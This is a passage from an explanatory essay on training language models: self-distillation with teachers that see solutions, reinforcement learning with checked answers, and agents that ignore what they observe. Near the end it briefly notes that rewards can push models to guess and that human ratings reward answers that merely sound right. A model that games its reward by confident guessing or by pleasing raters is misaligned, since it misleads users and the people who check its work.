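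The teacher sees the last token of the student's attempt and recommends it at every position. If the teacher wrote the answer itself, all its tokens would match and it would always succeed. Suppose T is 3 and the student has written 0, 1 so far. The attempt is equally likely to end in 0 or 1, so the teacher's average recommendation is 1/2 for each token. The same is true at every position in an answer of any length. The student already gives each token a probability of 1/2, so training changes nothing.

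The student could win this game without the teacher's private information by writing 0 every time. Retraining on its own successes, as in the card game, would also work. Every token in a successful answer matches the first, so after one exact round the student would always succeed. But it would first need some successes, and with 20 tokens each would take about half a million attempts.

Feng and colleagues also prove that the student can improve if the teacher's advice, on average, still favours tokens that give the student a better chance of success when it continues in its usual way. For example, advice to check a calculation may be useful whatever the answer is, but advice to write a particular number may depend on the teacher having seen the solution.

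Hossain and colleagues measured how much the solution helps a teacher. They cut off a small model's attempts at various points and let it continue with different information. The table shows how often the model then reached the correct answer.

| Extra information | Continuing an attempt that had failed | Continuing an attempt that had succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 95% |
| Solution to another problem | 32% | 91% |
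| Final answer only | 61% | 98% |
| Full solution | 77% | 99% |

The 40-percentage-point advantage on failed attempts came from information the student would not have in a test. About 70 per cent of the training attempts never reached a correct answer, so most of the training happened where the teacher relied most on the solution. The method also helped larger models less. It raised average scores on three mathematics competitions by 3.05 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 for one with 4 billion and 0.14 for one with 8 billion.

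Hossain and colleagues therefore trained mostly on attempts that had reached the correct answer, and replaced the written solution with another of the model's own attempts. This raised scores by 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three model sizes. The model had to generate more attempts, and a program had to check the final answers, so the improvement relied on feedback on the model's own results as well as the teacher's advice.

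### Disagreement over what the solution adds

A student can improve in self-distillation for reasons unrelated to the solution. Many recent models can either answer directly or write out long reasoning first. In the usual set-up, the student answers directly during training but the teacher is in reasoning mode, so the student may learn from the difference between the two modes.

*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers that saw different versions of the solution with teachers that saw none. The student's score rose by 1.8 percentage points when the teacher saw no solution, 1.7 when it saw the answer to a different problem, 2.4 when it saw a complete record of the reasoning and 3.1 when it saw a polished solution. The polished solution's advantage lost statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.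 In a second family of models, the complete record added 2 points halfway through training. When the students wrote long reasoning during training instead of short answers, the gains in both families turned into losses.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, using three models of different sizes. Average accuracy rose from 53.5 to 56.2 per cent in the usual set-up, and to 55.4 per cent without the solution. When the student and teacher both used reasoning mode, accuracy fell to 50.7 per cent. In further tests on mathematics and programming, the method helped only some models under narrow conditions, and training sometimes collapsed into repetitive or corrupted text.

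Other studies found larger benefits. Feng and colleagues trained the teacher as well as the student. They showed the teacher each complete attempt and rewarded it for finding correct continuations that the student was also likely to write. The average competition score reached 48.4 per cent, compared with 42.8 for standard self-distillation, 40.5 for reinforcement learning alone and 38.6 before training. Neither showing the teacher complete attempts nor training it added more than 0.6 points without the other. This fits their theory, in which a teacher that uses private information well helps only if the student can follow its advice.

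Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, studied agents that plan trips and help shoppers. Their teacher model saw a stronger model's actions on the same task, but not its reasoning. They trained teacher and student together, rewarded success and penalised the teacher for moving too far from what the student would do. The students outperformed models that first imitated the stronger model's full reasoning and then learned from rewards. Because the method also used rewards, its success does not show that privileged information would be enough by itself.

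These findings conflict less than they seem, because the methods that gained most also rewarded success or checked the student's answers. Many of the differences are also small compared with the uncertainty in the tests. Robert and Qader note that one popular competition has only 30 questions, so one question changes the score by more than three points. They also report that some models in the Qwen family, which most of these studies used, can improve even when the training signal is random.

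### Feedback on the model's own answers

According to Robert and Qader, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has been the main way to improve reasoning in language models since the release of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model being trained writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks each one, for example by comparing the final number with the correct one or by running the code. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

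This feedback concerns the model's own actions. A mathematician may have relied on knowledge that isn't in the written proof, but checking the model's answer shows how it does with the knowledge it has. In Gao's account, an overconfident or underconfident agent earns less reward, so training pushes it towards the right level of confidence. Schulman similarly proposed using imitation to teach a model how to express uncertainty, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

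Current models are therefore not pure imitators, and their successes in mathematics and programming do not refute the result about observational records. That result limits what an agent can work out from records and stated assumptions alone, and does not apply to a model that also acts and sees what happens. A model can also search for facts that a writer left out. Some of its training text describes experiments, which can teach it how to find things out, as happened with the imitators that copied an experimenter.

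Imitation still matters because it provides the starting point for training on scored answers. If every answer in a group fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that group. Goldberg describes the same difficulty with admissions of ignorance. If a model never says "I don't know", training cannot reward it for saying so, and developers may first need to teach the phrase by imitation.

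The reward also has to measure the right thing. If it gives no credit for admitting ignorance, reinforcement learning can encourage the guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe. When a program can't check an answer, developers often rely on human ratings, and Schulman warned that these ratings reward answers that sound right. Raters may also lack the information to check a claim.

An agent that learns from its own actions may still misinterpret them. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that do household tasks in a text simulation. An agent might see a knife on a table and then keep looking for a knife. The researchers collected 100 cases in which agents ignored what they had just observed, and used yes-or-no questions to track what the agents took to be true. Before acting, the agents favored neither answer. After acting, but before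 seeing the result, they strongly favored the wrong answer, and seeing the result barely changed this. The pattern appeared in agents trained by imitation and in those trained by reinforcement learning.

The agents performed better when they stated what they expected, compared it with what they saw, and then updated their description of the situation. On unfamiliar household tasks, this raised the success rate of a small model trained by imitation from 20.1 to 33.6 per cent, and that of one trained by reinforcement learning from 44.0 to 49.3 per cent. The agents' behaviour resembles self-delusion, because their own actions shifted their beliefs before any evidence arrived. But an action can also be a good reason to expect a particular result, and the researchers selected cases in which the agents had gone wrong. The study therefore does not establish that the agents mistook their own actions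 for those of a better-informed demonstrator.
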